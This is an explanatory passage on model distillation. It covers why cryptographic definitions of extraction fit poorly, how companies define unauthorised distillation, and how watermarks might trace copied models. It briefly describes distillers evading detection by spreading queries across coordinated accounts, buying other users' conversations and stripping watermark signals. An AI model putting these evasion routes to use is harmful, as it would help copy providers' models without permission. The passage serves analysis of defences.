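Cryptographers have a usable definition for exact extraction. Ito and colleagues call two classifiers equivalent, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if they give the same label with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ on inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

This definition doesn't work for distillation. A student model can learn to program from Claude's answers and still write different programs, so the definition wouldn't count it as a copy. On the other hand, if two companies independently build digit readers with 99% accuracy, the readers will agree on at least 98% of digits without copying.

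The companies therefore define the offence by whether they gave permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes it as "systematic and unauthorized" use of a model's outputs to train or improve another, and Anthropic's definition also depends on authorisation. But a company can't tell from a prompt what its sender will do with the answer. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis that any customer might send, which became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A distiller can avoid that pattern by buying other people's conversations with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as hard to stop.

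Cryptography is unlikely to keep a language model's answers useful to customers while preventing others from training a copy on them. Kearns and Valiant proved that some functions are too hard to learn from examples, but a language model's abilities are unlikely to be among them, because the model itself learned most of those abilities from examples.

A watermark could at least provide evidence after a model has been copied. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta found that a model trained on text with a green-word watermark learns some of the same word preferences. They could detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. An undetectable watermark would be much less useful. A student model might memorise marked passages, but to write new text with the same mark it would have to predict a pseudorandom function. A developer who wants to trace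 copying therefore has reason to choose a watermark that slightly changes the model's answers, but distillers can look for those changes and try to remove them.
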